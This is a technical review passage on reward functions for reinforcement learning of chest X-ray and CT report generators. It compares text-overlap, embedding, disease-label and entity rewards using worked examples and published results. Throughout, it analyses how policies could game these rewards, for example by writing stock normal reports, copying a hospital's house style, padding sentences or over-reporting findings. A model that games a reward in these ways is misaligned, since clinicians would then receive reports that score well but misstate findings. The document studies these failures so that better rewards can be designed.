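Google's system sampled 15 translations of each sentence and subtracted their mean reward, much as GRPO does. (A different metric, for grammar correction, is also called GLEU and served as the reward in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017).)

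ROUGE-L comes from Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, a set of metrics for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, precision is $L/c$, recall is $L/r$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{c + r}.$$

### A wrong report that outscores a correct one

Suppose the radiologist wrote: "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." The policy samples two reports:

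- Report A: "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal."
- Report B: "A little effusion on the right. Lungs without pneumothorax. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged."

Report A negates the only abnormal finding, and Report B is correct. Ignoring case and punctuation, Report A has nine words. Eight of them match, because clipping counts only one of the two uses of "no". Seven of its eight two-word phrases also match. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-10/9} = 0.895$, so BLEU-2 is $0.895 \times \sqrt{8/9 \times 7/8} = 0.79$. The longest common sequence has eight words, from "pleural" to "normal", so the ROUGE-L F1 is $16/19 = 0.84$.

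Report B has 13 words and shares only "effusion", "right" and "pneumothorax" with the reference. No two-word phrase matches, so BLEU-2 is zero. "Effusion" and "right" come in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence has only two words, and ROUGE-L is $4/23 = 0.17$. If these two reports formed a GRPO group, training would make the false report more likely.

The table adds three more reports, which differ from the reference only in how they treat the effusion.

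| Treatment of the effusion | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L F1 | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A: "No pleural effusion" | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Report B: correct, in other words | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| "Possible pleural effusion" | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| "Small left pleural effusion" | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| No mention | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Placing the effusion on the wrong side lowers the score only slightly. A report that falsely denies the effusion scores much higher than one that doesn't mention it, because the extra words match the reference and make the report longer.

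### Exploits that follow from the formulas

Report A consists entirely of stock sentences describing normal findings. A policy that wrote it for every patient would score 1 whenever the radiologist had written the same text, and about 0.8 for this patient with an effusion. The policy would therefore gain only a little more reward by learning to find the effusion.

The formulas also determine how probable a finding must be before mentioning it raises the expected reward. Suppose the reference will be either the effusion report above or the all-normal text of Report A. ROUGE-L F1 and GLEU are symmetric, so falsely reporting the effusion lowers the reward exactly as much as falsely denying it. Denying the effusion therefore has the higher expected reward whenever its probability is below 50%. A doctor would want to hear about a possible pneumothorax at far lower odds. Hedging doesn't help, since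 "possible pleural effusion" scores no better than a denial if the effusion is present and worse if it isn't.

In practice the threshold should be above 50%, because radiologists describe an effusion in many ways, such as "trace", "moderate" or "layering", but deny one in only a few. A correct positive sentence will therefore usually miss some of the reference's words, while a correct denial often matches in full. This effect is strongest for rare findings, which already have a low probability and have no standard wording.

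The third exploit is copying the training hospital's house style. Report B lost almost all its reward because of its wording. A policy can raise its reward by learning that hospital's usual phrases and their order, including remarks such as "unchanged" that refer to earlier images it never received.

A policy may not respond to these incentives in a short training run. The incentives also depend on the policy knowing little more about the image than it did after SFT. If it learns to recognise effusions reliably, the report that mentions them earns the highest overlap reward.

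### What trained models show

Jing and colleagues built one of the first reinforcement-learning systems for chest X-ray reports and used BLEU-4 as its reward. A planner network analyzed an area of the image and then chose one of two writer networks, one for normal sentences and one for abnormal ones. Each sentence's reward was the increase in BLEU-4 it produced, plus a discounted share of later increases. Because normal sentences are much more common, the team scored the two kinds separately.

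This split would have penalized Report A, which has no abnormal sentence to match with "Small right pleural effusion". It would not have helped Report B, whose sentence about the effusion shares no two-word phrase with the reference. *A survey on automatic generation of medical imaging reports* (Pang, Li and Zhao, 2023) describes another early system, which combined a language reward with one for clinical coherence.

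DeepMedix-R1 is a recent system with an overlap reward. For report writing, Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*, set the main part of the reward to

$$r_a = 1.5 \times \frac{\text{BLEU-1} + \text{BLEU-4} + \text{ROUGE-L}}{3}.$$

The total reward was $0.9\,r_a$, plus 0.1 for the required format, plus a bonus for image coordinates in the model's written reasoning. The bonus depended on the number of coordinates, with a penalty for those outside the image, but not on whether they marked the right place. As published, its formula has a minimum of 0.15 and no maximum, though Zhu and colleagues may have meant 0.15 as a cap.

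The table compares the model after its first supervised stage with the final DeepMedix-R1.

| Test set | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR findings | 0.087 → 0.106 | 0.287 → 0.329 | 0.396 → 0.519 | 0.227 → 0.313 |
| MIMIC-CXR impressions | 0.115 → 0.083 | 0.209 → 0.219 | 0.374 → 0.449 | 0.210 → 0.270 |
| IU-Xray findings | 0.122 → 0.136 | 0.338 → 0.375 | 0.385 → 0.391 | 0.163 → 0.250 |
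| IU-Xray impressions | 0.231 → 0.238 | 0.322 → 0.346 | 0.585 → 0.592 | 0.116 → 0.206 |

Macro F1 rose on all four test sets, whereas it should have fallen if the policy had learned to drop rare findings. On MIMIC-CXR impressions, BLEU-4 fell even though it was part of the reward.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the overlap reward. Only 2,972 of the 6,600 examples in the reinforcement-learning stage were report-writing tasks. The other 3,628 were questions about X-rays, many with answers that a program could check exactly. The final model had also trained on about 3,900 examples of written reasoning. Four physicians reviewed its reasoning favourably, but they compared it with the reasoning of a general-purpose model, not with that of the model before reinforcement learning.

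The reports show some signs of the predicted habits. On two of the four test sets, they drifted towards a standard length of 40 to 60 tokens. In one published case, the radiologist noted several old rib fractures and streaky opacities at the base of both lungs, but DeepMedix-R1 reported no abnormalities and described the ribs as intact in its reasoning. The model had missed the same findings before reinforcement learning, so the reward did not cause the error but failed to correct it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU and ROUGE-L fail to capture clinical validity.

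Clearer evidence comes from *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026), which included an exact-match reward as a baseline. *SemEnrich*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, defines this reward as 1 if the Impression matches the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. It is the strictest possible overlap reward, and the Impressions most likely to earn it are stock phrases for a normal X-ray.

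Gulluk and colleagues trained three models on each of two datasets, and the exact-match reward lowered the CheXbert F1 of the Impressions in all six cases. On MIMIC-CXR, the average CheXbert F1 fell from 0.606 to 0.566, while BERTScore rose from 0.329 to 0.359. RadGraph F1, which measures agreement on clinical entities and their relations, rose from 0.204 to 0.262. A shift towards stock phrasing for normal Impressions would explain this pattern, though counting the normal reports would test this more directly.

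Repetitive reports are weaker evidence against overlap rewards, because models trained only by imitation also write them and other rewards can produce them too. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Quality and Diversity through Reinforcement Learning*, Parres, Albiol and Paredes (2024) weighted BERTScore and RadGraph equally, and their policy became highly repetitive at high learning rates.

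### Why overlap rewards can still work

Computing overlap scores means counting n-grams, which requires no neural network. Scoring therefore hardly slows training, and the policy has no scoring network to exploit with odd wording.

They are also dense, meaning small changes in a report usually change its score. GLEU and ROUGE-L should therefore give tied scores much less often than label rewards do, although BLEU-4 can be zero for every report in a group.

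Overlap scores are also lower for broken grammar, since scrambled or unfinished sentences match fewer phrases. Parres and colleagues found that their models sometimes wrote incomplete sentences, and they think the policy had learned that certain fragments raise entity scores such as RadGraph F1. They included BERTScore in the reward to encourage good grammar, but this did not fully prevent the problem.

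The comparison of Reports A and B also exaggerates the danger. After SFT, a policy writes mostly in the style of its training data, so a report as unusual as B will rarely appear in a group. A more typical group would contain Report A and several reports with the usual phrase "small right pleural effusion," and the correct ones would get the higher reward. Overlap tracks clinical content best when the samples share the same phrasing and differ mainly in their findings. This may help explain why a BLEU-4 reward raised clinical scores in a 2026 experiment covered later.

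### Comparing meaning with embeddings

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, arranged so that similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. *BERTScore* (2019) uses a language model to compute an embedding for every token in its context. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the candidate and token $j$ of the reference, and $c$ and $r$ now count tokens, then

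$$P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Report B can now earn credit for "little" and "cardiac", which resemble "small" and "heart". But Report A still scores well, because nearly all its words appear in the reference. Both uses of "no" can match the reference's single "no", since BERTScore has no clipping. The embedding of "effusion" changes somewhat when "no" comes before it, but every token has equal weight, so one reversed finding has a limited effect on the average.

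Gulluk and colleagues compare whole sentences instead. They argue that the findings in a chest X-ray report are largely independent and can come in any order, so a reward should treat them as an unordered set. Parres and colleagues had used the same property by shuffling the sentences of the reference reports during training, which raised CheXbert F1 from 64.2 to 66.2.

In SDR, short for set-distance rewards, a fixed model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each sentence into an embedding. The distance between two sentences is $d = (1 - s)/2$, where $s$ is their cosine similarity. For a generated set $X$ of $n$ sentences and a reference set $Y$ of $m$ sentences, the Chamfer distance is

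$$D(X,Y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X}\min_{y \in Y} d(x,y) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y \in Y}\min_{x \in X} d(x,y)\right).$$

The first sum penalises generated sentences that resemble nothing in the reference, and the second penalises reference sentences that the generated report does not cover. The reward is $1 - D$, summed over Findings and Impression, plus 1 for the correct format. A harsher version uses the Hausdorff distance, which replaces the averages with the worst match in either direction.

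The table shows scores for the Findings section, averaged over three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The format-only reward is a control. On MIMIC-CXR it changed the SFT model's averages by at most 0.005.

| Dataset and reward | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXGradient, format only | 0.332 | 0.239 | 0.692 |
| ReXGradient, Chamfer | 0.353 | 0.254 | 0.718 |
| ReXGradient, Hausdorff | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.699 |
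| MIMIC-CXR, format only | 0.316 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Chamfer | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Hausdorff | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

The gains are real but small, and the BERTScore gains are the least informative because BERTScore, like the rewards, measures similarity between embeddings. Some scores also fell sharply despite the average gains. With the Chamfer reward on ReXGradient, the smallest model's RadGraph F1 fell from 0.247 to 0.224 for Findings and from 0.224 to 0.160 for Impressions, while its BERTScore and CheXbert F1 rose. With the Hausdorff reward on MIMIC-CXR Impressions, the same model's RadGraph F1 fell from 0.219 to 0.147. The policy may have shifted towards sentences with embeddings similar to those of the reference report but different clinical details.

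Chamfer distance also allows a kind of padding that BLEU's clipping was designed to prevent. Several generated sentences can match the same reference sentence, so a policy could add "There is no pneumothorax" after "No pneumothorax". The extra sentence is very close to the reference sentence, so it reduces the penalty for any wrong sentence. This follows from the formula, but we can't tell from the published scores whether the trained models did it.

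The same experiments show how strongly style affects similarity scores. Gulluk and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, to write reports with and without five example reports in the prompt. The examples raised its BERTScore from 0.206 to 0.292 and its RadGraph F1 from 0.081 to 0.167, but its CheXbert F1 only from 0.695 to 0.699. The examples improved its wording far more than its identification of diseases. Mistral-Small, another general-purpose model, did improve on all three scores.

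### Whether embeddings register negation

A set-distance reward distinguishes Report A from a correct report only if the embedding of "No pleural effusion" is far from that of "Small right pleural effusion". The other two sentences of Report A match the reference exactly, so its Chamfer distance is at most $d/3$, where $d$ is the distance between the two effusion sentences. If their cosine similarity were 0.7, $d$ would be 0.15 and Report A would receive at least 0.95 out of 1. Even with a similarity of zero, it would receive at least 0.83.

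Report B has no exact matches. If each of its sentences also had a similarity of 0.7 to its closest counterpart, it would earn 0.85 and again score below Report A. For B to score higher, its paraphrases would have to be, on average, less than a third as far from the reference as the false denial is. Embeddings therefore need to place a negated sentence much farther from the original than a reworded one.

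*SemEnrich* provides indirect evidence that sentence embeddings capture negation to some degree. It grouped sentences from training reports by their embeddings and labelled each group normal or abnormal. In the normal groups it used to add sentences to reports, about 99.8% of the sentences were in fact normal, weighted by how often it used each group. If the embeddings had ignored negation, "no pleural effusion" and "small pleural effusion" would often have been grouped together.

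This result came from a different embedding model and covers only the groups that *SemEnrich* used. The best-performing clustering method left 118,058 of 184,535 sentences without a group. The result also shows only that normal sentences are closer to one another than to abnormal ones, which is a weaker condition than Report B requires.

*SemEnrich* also used its groups as a reward, which avoids the problem of small distances. The reward is the F1 score between the groups in the generated and reference Findings, plus the exact-match reward. If the grouping separates denials from positive findings, Report A matches two groups out of three and earns 0.67 for its Findings. If it places paraphrases together, Report B earns 1. Adding the F1 score to the exact-match reward raised BERTScore by 3.1% and ROUGE-L by 14.2%. Rare findings remain a weakness, because sentences with few close neighbours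 are the most likely to have no group.

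## What can be verified in a report: disease labels and clinical entities

Report B was correct but lost almost all its text-overlap reward because of its wording. A reward can avoid this by comparing clinical facts extracted from the sampled report and the reference report instead of comparing their words. Developers often call such rewards verifiable because a fixed procedure computes them without a human rater. But the procedure checks only whether the two reports agree and never uses the image, so a correct generated report can still lose reward if the radiologist left something out of the reference report or made a mistake in it.

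A reward can also check a report exactly without checking whether its findings are correct. *DobicVLM* (2026) gives a weight of 0.30 to correct section headings, 0.30 to the share of listed anatomical terms that the report mentions, and 0.05 to a length within set limits. The remaining 0.35 goes to the ROUGE-L overlap of the Impression. A fixed text with the right headings and length and every listed term would earn at least 0.65 out of 1, whatever the X-ray showed.

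### Where the comparison goes wrong

*Faithful AI in Medicine* (Xie, Schenck and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes statements that contradict a reference from those it can neither confirm nor refute. If the radiologist wrote only that there was no left pleural effusion, a generated sentence about a right effusion belongs to the second group. That sentence may be true, but a reward still has to score it, and most rewards count it as an error.

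Misreading the report is usually a smaller problem than the mismatch between the report and the image. Chambon and colleagues found that automatic labels agree far better with radiologists' reading of the reports than with their reading of the images. Extraction can work well for CT too. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find 30 conditions in abdominal CT reports, and it reached a micro F1 of 0.98 on 447 reports they had labelled by hand. Its weakest label, at 0.87, was free air, which can mean a perforated bowel. But these averages come from reports written by people, and a policy can learn a phrase that the extractor misreads and use it in every report.

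Preparing the reference reports can also introduce errors. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) warns that many studies reformatted the radiologists' reports so heavily that labels extracted from the reformatted text no longer matched the original reports.

Radiologists also hedge, and papers score hedged findings differently. If the reference states an effusion and the sampled report says "possible effusion", *Understanding transfer learning for chest radiograph clinical report generation* (Vendrow and Schonfeld, 2023) gives no credit, because it counts only positive labels. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) gives half credit. *MRG-R1* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treat uncertain mentions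 as positive and give full credit. Full credit avoids penalizing a sensible hedge, but it also gives the policy no extra reward for a definite statement when the image is clear.

Reports are just as ambiguous when they don't mention a disease. Liu and colleagues treat an unmentioned disease as absent, because each disease is rare and is even less likely to be present when the labeller marks it "not mentioned". This is reasonable for a pneumothorax, which a radiologist is unlikely to leave out, but less safe for an old rib fracture unrelated to the reason for the scan.

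Mentions of earlier scans cause a different kind of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reference reports mention previous examinations, although their model received only the current image. In one published case, their baseline model wrote that nothing relevant had changed since the previous radiograph, which it had never seen. Disease labels don't cover change over time, so a reward based on them doesn't penalize an invented comparison. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* addresses this by giving the model a report on the patient's previous study. That report is also generated, because a radiologist's may not be available in practice. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the reference reports, so that "The 2 cm nodule is stable" became "There is a 2 cm nodule."

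### CheXbert F1

CheXbert is a classifier that reads a chest X-ray report and gives each of 14 labels one of four values: positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Twelve labels are diseases and other abnormalities, such as pleural effusion, pneumothorax and fracture. The other two are support devices and "No Finding". An older program, the CheXpert labeller, assigns the same labels using hand-written rules.

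CheXbert F1 compares the positive labels of the two reports:

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \frac{1}{2}(FP + FN)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of labels that are positive in both reports, $FP$ the number positive only in the generated report, and $FN$ the number positive only in the reference.

The F1 score depends heavily on how researchers average it across labels. Suppose that, among 100 patients, 40 have an effusion and 4 have a fracture. A model finds 32 of the effusions, reports 8 false ones and reports no fractures. Its F1 is 0.80 for effusion and 0 for fracture, so the macro average is 0.40. The micro average, which pools all the counts, is 0.76. The same F1 can also mean quite different things in different papers because the labeller and the number of labels vary. The studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed used either CheXpert or CheXbert as the labeller, and some reported five labels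 instead of 14.

Reinforcement learning requires a third average because each sampled report must have its own score. The usual reward is the F1 across the 14 labels of a single report. If CheXbert labels both effusion reports correctly, this reward scores them correctly. Report A has no positive disease label and scores 0, while Report B scores 1.

This reward also changes how probable a doubtful finding must be before mentioning it raises the expected score. If the sampled report has $n$ positive labels and the reference has $m$, then $F_1 = 2\,TP/(n+m)$. For a given $m$, adding one more positive label raises the expected score whenever its probability of being correct is above $F_1/2$. For example, if a report names two findings, one of them correct, and the reference also has two, its F1 is 0.5, so adding a third finding raises the expected score at any probability above 25%. With text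 overlap, the threshold was 50% or higher. The lower threshold suits a dangerous finding such as a pneumothorax, but the reward applies it equally to minor findings, which encourages over-reporting.

The 14 labels omit much of what a doctor needs to know:

- "Small left effusion" and "large right effusion" receive the same label, since side, size and severity don't count.
- A breathing tube in the wrong place and one in the right place both make "support devices" positive.
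- Findings outside the list count for nothing. In one of Chen and colleagues' published cases, the radiologist noted scoliosis and an old deformity of the left collarbone. The trained model mentioned neither.

Labels don't measure the quality of the prose either. A report containing only the word "effusion" could receive the maximum label score for this patient. Lu and colleagues therefore train their DEER framework in two phases. The first rewards only the labels, using CheXbert F1, and the second adds BLEU-2 with a small weight to restore fluency. Label rewards can also be unstable. Guo and colleagues found that scores from the CheXpert labeller varied widely within groups of four reports, and training on them repeatedly collapsed early.

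### RadGraph F1

RadGraph is a collection of chest X-ray reports in which annotators marked clinical entities and the relations between them. A model trained on it can mark up new reports in the same way. Each entity is a word or short phrase that names a body part or an observation, and the model marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain. In "small right pleural effusion", for example, one relation records that "small" modifies "effusion", and another that the effusion is located at "pleural".

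RadGraph F1 measures the overlap between the marked-up versions of two reports. Its simplest variant compares only the entities and their types. The partial variant also requires matching entities to agree on whether they have any relation. The complete variant requires the relations to match, including the entity at the other end.

The table gives new scores for the effusion reports, assuming both extractors mark up the text as a careful reader would. The reports in the last two rows differ from the reference only in how they describe the effusion.

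| Treatment of the effusion | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1, entities | RadGraph F1, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A: "No pleural effusion" | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Report B: correct, in other words | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| "Small left pleural effusion" | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| No mention | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Unlike CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1 registers the wrong side, but it still ranks the false Report A above the correct Report B. Five of Report A's six entities match the reference, and only the effusion has the wrong status. Report B uses "cardiac silhouette" where the reference has "heart size", and "little" where it has "small", so most of its entities have no match. The complete variant makes this worse, because a paraphrase usually changes the relations too. RadGraph F1 covers more clinical detail than labels do, but it brings back some of the dependence on wording, and in one later experiment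 a policy exploited it.

### Clinical rewards from 2019 to 2022

Liu and colleagues built one of the first rewards from disease labels. They were worried that a model trained on text overlap would learn to mention disease names without getting their status right. Their Clinically Coherent Reward adds up the agreement on each label $t$:

$$r(Y, Y^*) = \sum_t \sum_{s \in \{+,-\}} p(s \mid l_t(Y))\; p(s \mid l_t(Y^*))$$

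Here $l_t(Y)$ is the value that the CheXpert labeller gives to label $t$ in the sampled report $Y$, $Y^*$ is the reference report, and $s$ indicates whether the patient has the disease. Liu and colleagues assumed that a positive label means the disease is present, a negative or missing label means it is absent, and an uncertain label means a 50% chance that it is present. Each label then contributes 1 if the reports agree, 0 if they disagree, and 0.5 if either is uncertain.

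With 13 labels, Report A would score 12 out of 13, because it agrees with the reference that 12 conditions are absent. Comparing each sample with others removes this shared credit, but a missed effusion still lowers the reward exactly as much as a false one, so the threshold for mentioning a finding is again 50%. Combined with a reward for CIDEr, a text-overlap metric, the method improved both overlap scores and CheXpert accuracy over several baselines on MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray.

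Research on summarising radiology reports, where the input is text, used similar rewards. Xie and colleagues describe an early finding that nearly 30% of the summaries written by neural networks contained factual errors. Training with label agreement as the reward then raised this agreement by 10%.

The next step was to reward entities, which cover more than a fixed list of diseases. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a program to extract anatomical and disease terms from the generated and reference reports, then computed the F1 between the two sets of terms. This reward ignores negation. In their example, one report described a left pleural effusion and the other ruled it out, yet "pleural" and "effusion" both counted as matches.

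Optimising this reward led to over-reporting of disease, so Miura and colleagues added a second model that classifies whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. An entity no longer counts if its sentence contradicts the most similar sentence in the other report. It can also count without an exact match if that similar sentence entails the entity's sentence. Existing models for this task handled radiology poorly, so the team added 6,000 sentence pairs, generated from MIMIC-CXR with simple rules, to the training data. Accuracy on 480 pairs labelled by experts rose from 53.3% to 77.8%, which still left more than a fifth of the pairs misclassified.

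Miura and colleagues trained their final system with the self-critical method, combining the entity reward with BERTScore and ordinary supervised training. They report that it raised clinical F1 by 22.1 points, or 63.9%, which implies a rise from about 34.6 to 56.7. Reinforcement learning probably explains only part of this. Vendrow and Schonfeld later trained the same architecture without reinforcement learning, using an image encoder already trained on chest X-rays, and reached 51.2. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but the rewards more plausibly added about five points than 22.

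In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) replaced the separate entity and entailment models with RadGraph, which itself marks presence and absence. They report improvements of up to 14.2% and 25.3% on metrics of factual correctness and completeness on two public datasets. A related experiment on summaries gives some evidence that such gains extend beyond the rewarded score. Xie and colleagues report that training on RadGraph scores raised those scores by 2.3 to 5.0% and CheXpert F1 by 3.6 to 5.1%. However, a summariser doesn't have to interpret an image, so the result may not carry over to report generation.

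### Facts extracted by a language model

The reward in *OraPO* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require matching words. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, breaks the sampled report into short factual statements such as "linear atelectasis at the left base" (a partial collapse at the bottom of the left lung). A language model then decides which of the 14 CheXpert labels these statements support, and the reward compares those labels with the ones extracted from the reference. This method should recognise that "a little effusion on the right" means a pleural effusion. The statements can include more detail, but only the 14 labels affect the score. *OraPO* leaves location, side, size, severity and change over time to future work.

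The reward is an $F_\beta$ score, computed from precision $P$ (the share of reported findings that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of reference findings that the report mentions):

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. By the same reasoning as for F1, an extra finding is worth mentioning when its probability of being right is above $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. With $\beta = 2$ and a current score of 0.5, the threshold is only 10%.

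OraPO starts from a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters and no supervised training on X-rays. In the first 50 steps of plain GRPO, every report scored zero in about 30% of groups. When many of the reports for an image score zero, OraPO gives more weight to a DPO update, which treats the radiologist's report as preferred and the model's own reports as rejected. With 1,000 training studies, the fact-based reward raised macro F1 on CheXpert Plus from 0.034 to 0.291, and adding DPO raised it to 0.341. Replacing DPO with supervised training on the same reports gave only 0.106. The team attributes this to imitation showing the model what to write but never penalising a report that misses everything.

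The table compares OraPO with MambaXray-L, an earlier system trained on 1.27 million samples. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1.

| Test set and average | OraPO | MambaXray-L |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus, macro | 0.237, 0.832, 0.341 | 0.377, 0.319, 0.335 |
| MIMIC-CXR, macro | 0.242, 0.891, 0.357 | 0.371, 0.321, 0.340 |
| MIMIC-CXR, micro | 0.342, 0.811, 0.481 | 0.561, 0.460, 0.505 |
| Radiologists' labels, macro | 0.234, 0.641, 0.288 | 0.395, 0.326, 0.280 |

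OraPO has a higher macro F1 than MambaXray-L but a lower micro F1, so which system ranks higher depends on the average used. OraPO also reports much more disease. Dividing micro recall by micro precision shows that it produced about 2.4 positive labels for every one in the reference reports, compared with 0.8 for MambaXray-L. Roughly two-thirds of OraPO's positive labels were wrong.

A model may be able to earn some of this score with little information from the image. In CheXpert Plus, 39% of images show a pleural effusion, so a system that reported one for every patient would earn an F1 of 0.56 on that label. The OraPO team defends the trade-off by arguing that radiologists review the drafts and would rather delete a false finding than miss a real one. That is a fair argument for moderate over-reporting, but a doctor who must reject two findings for each one confirmed may stop reading carefully.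 The training data probably added to the bias, since the team chose studies with balanced labels, which makes rare diseases look more common than they are.

The last row is the most informative, because three radiologists labelled those 200 studies. Measured against their labels, OraPO's F1 is only 0.008 higher than MambaXray-L's, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.301, higher than both.

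### Positive, negative and unmentioned findings

CheXbert F1 treats a false denial and an omission alike, since neither produces a positive label. MRG-R1 separates them. It converts each of 13 labels (leaving out "No Finding") into +1 for positive or uncertain, −1 for negative and 0 for not mentioned. The reward is based on the cosine similarity $c$ between the resulting vectors for the two reports:

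$$r = \max\left(\frac{c - m}{1 - m},\ 0\right)$$

The margin $m$ sets the similarity below which a report earns nothing.

For the effusion example, the reference vector has +1 for effusion and −1 for pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. Report B matches it exactly, so its similarity is 1. A report that left out the effusion would have a similarity of 0.82, and Report A, which denies it, has 0.33. With a margin of 0.5, the rewards would be 1, 0.63 and 0. This ordering makes clinical sense because falsely denying a finding can mislead a doctor more than omitting it.

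The formula gives a stock normal report a higher reward when the reference lists more negative findings, although a high margin limits the effect. If the reference has one positive label and six negative ones, a report that denies all seven has a similarity of 0.71, because six of the denials are correct. A correct denial that the radiologist didn't write down also lowers the score. Adding one to Report B would reduce its similarity from 1 to 0.87.

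Wang and colleagues tested several rewards, each time starting from the same medical vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The format reward in the table depends only on whether the reasoning and the report are inside the correct markers. All figures are CheXbert F1, in percent.

| Training | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| SFT | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Text-overlap reward | 23.0 | 12.7 |
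| Format reward | 29.7 | 26.6 |
| CheXbert F1 reward | 44.8 | 29.7 |
| CheXbert F1 and format rewards | 51.4 | 29.5 |
| Cosine reward | 49.7 | 38.7 |
| Cosine and format rewards | 51.9 | 40.4 |

The cosine reward clearly did better than CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR, and both did better than text overlap. Part of this lead is unsurprising, since CheXbert supplied both the reward and the evaluation. The format reward, which contains no clinical information, raised F1 on MIMIC-CXR by seven points, so some of the improvement may come from the model simply learning to write a usable report. The weak result for text overlap fits the earlier argument that overlap tracks clinical content best when the samples already share the radiologists' phrasing, which this starting model had not learned. On IU-Xray, the strongest system scored less than two points above an older one trained purely by imitation.

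### A lexicon for CT

Astra, which writes reports for chest and abdominal CT, uses a reward adapted from FORTE, a metric that sorts medical keywords into four groups: degree (such as "mild"), landmark ("right kidney"), feature ("thickening") and impression ("pancreatitis"). To build Astra's vocabulary, a language model collected candidate terms from 90,678 reports, and two clinicians helped remove irrelevant terms and group synonyms. Grouping synonyms lets two reports match even when they use different words for the same finding.

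The original metric paired similar sentences before comparing keywords, which could match a cyst in the liver with a cyst in the kidney. Astra writes its reports in a fixed order of body regions, so that keywords are compared only within the same region. The reward averages scores across the four groups and then across the regions, and it drops to zero if the program detects repetition.

Keyword matching checks size, location and appearance, which disease labels ignore, but it doesn't check which words belong together. If a scan shows a small nodule in the right lung and a large one in the left, a report that swaps their sizes contains the same lung keywords and would earn the same reward. Astra also doesn't learn to write negative findings, because the team removed them from the training reports. Removing them makes keyword matching more reliable, since "nodule" then almost always means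 that there is one, but radiologists must add the negatives themselves.

In experiments on CT-Rate, a public chest CT dataset, rewarding disease labels raised label F1, measured with the RadBERT classifier, from 0.510 to 0.547. The FORTE score stayed at 0.402, so the model named diseases more accurately without describing them any better. The lexicon reward raised label F1 to 0.548 and FORTE to 0.468. With the original FORTE keywords and pairing, label F1 fell slightly, from 0.510 to 0.499, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on careful vocabulary work. A text-overlap reward reached 0.531 on label F1 and 0.449 on FORTE, so it improved descriptive detail more than the label reward did. The references all followed one template by then, which should have made overlap more informative.

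The gain in label F1 is better evidence than the gain in FORTE because Astra's reward did not include RadBERT. Reinforcement learning raised label F1 relative to the supervised model by an average of 10.9% on datasets from the same sources as the training data, and by 32.3% on six datasets from other sources. On CT-Rate, however, accuracy improved in 39.6% of cases and declined in 21.9%.

### Choosing between missed and false findings

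A screening programme may want a model to mention every suspicion, while a doctor confirming a diagnosis may want only the findings that are nearly certain. Chen, Jin and colleagues built a single model that can do either. Its clinical reward is

$$R(\lambda) = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) R,$$

where $P$ and $R$ on the right are the precision and recall of the report's CheXbert labels. During training, each example receives a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The model takes this number as an input, and it adjusts the internal features from which the model writes. After training, a user can set $\lambda$ without retraining.

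In the earlier example, a report names two findings, one of them correct, and the reference has two. At $\lambda = 0.9$, adding a third finding raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 43% chance of being correct. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the threshold falls to 11%. At $\lambda = 0$, only recall counts, so naming every disease for every patient earns the maximum reward.

As intended, precision increased and recall fell as $\lambda$ rose, and F1 was highest at $\lambda = 0.3$. At that setting, the model had a precision of 0.505, a recall of 0.656 and an F1 of 0.571 on MIMIC-CXR, while the best earlier system in the comparison had an F1 of 0.505. The model produced about 1.3 positive labels for each one in the references, a much milder bias than OraPO's.

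The clinical reward and the comparison of samples in groups each improved F1. With neither, F1 was 0.342. Adding only the clinical reward raised it to 0.423, and adding only group comparison, with a reward based entirely on text overlap, raised it to 0.459. Using both raised it to 0.571. It is therefore easy to mistake an effect of the training algorithm for an effect of the reward.

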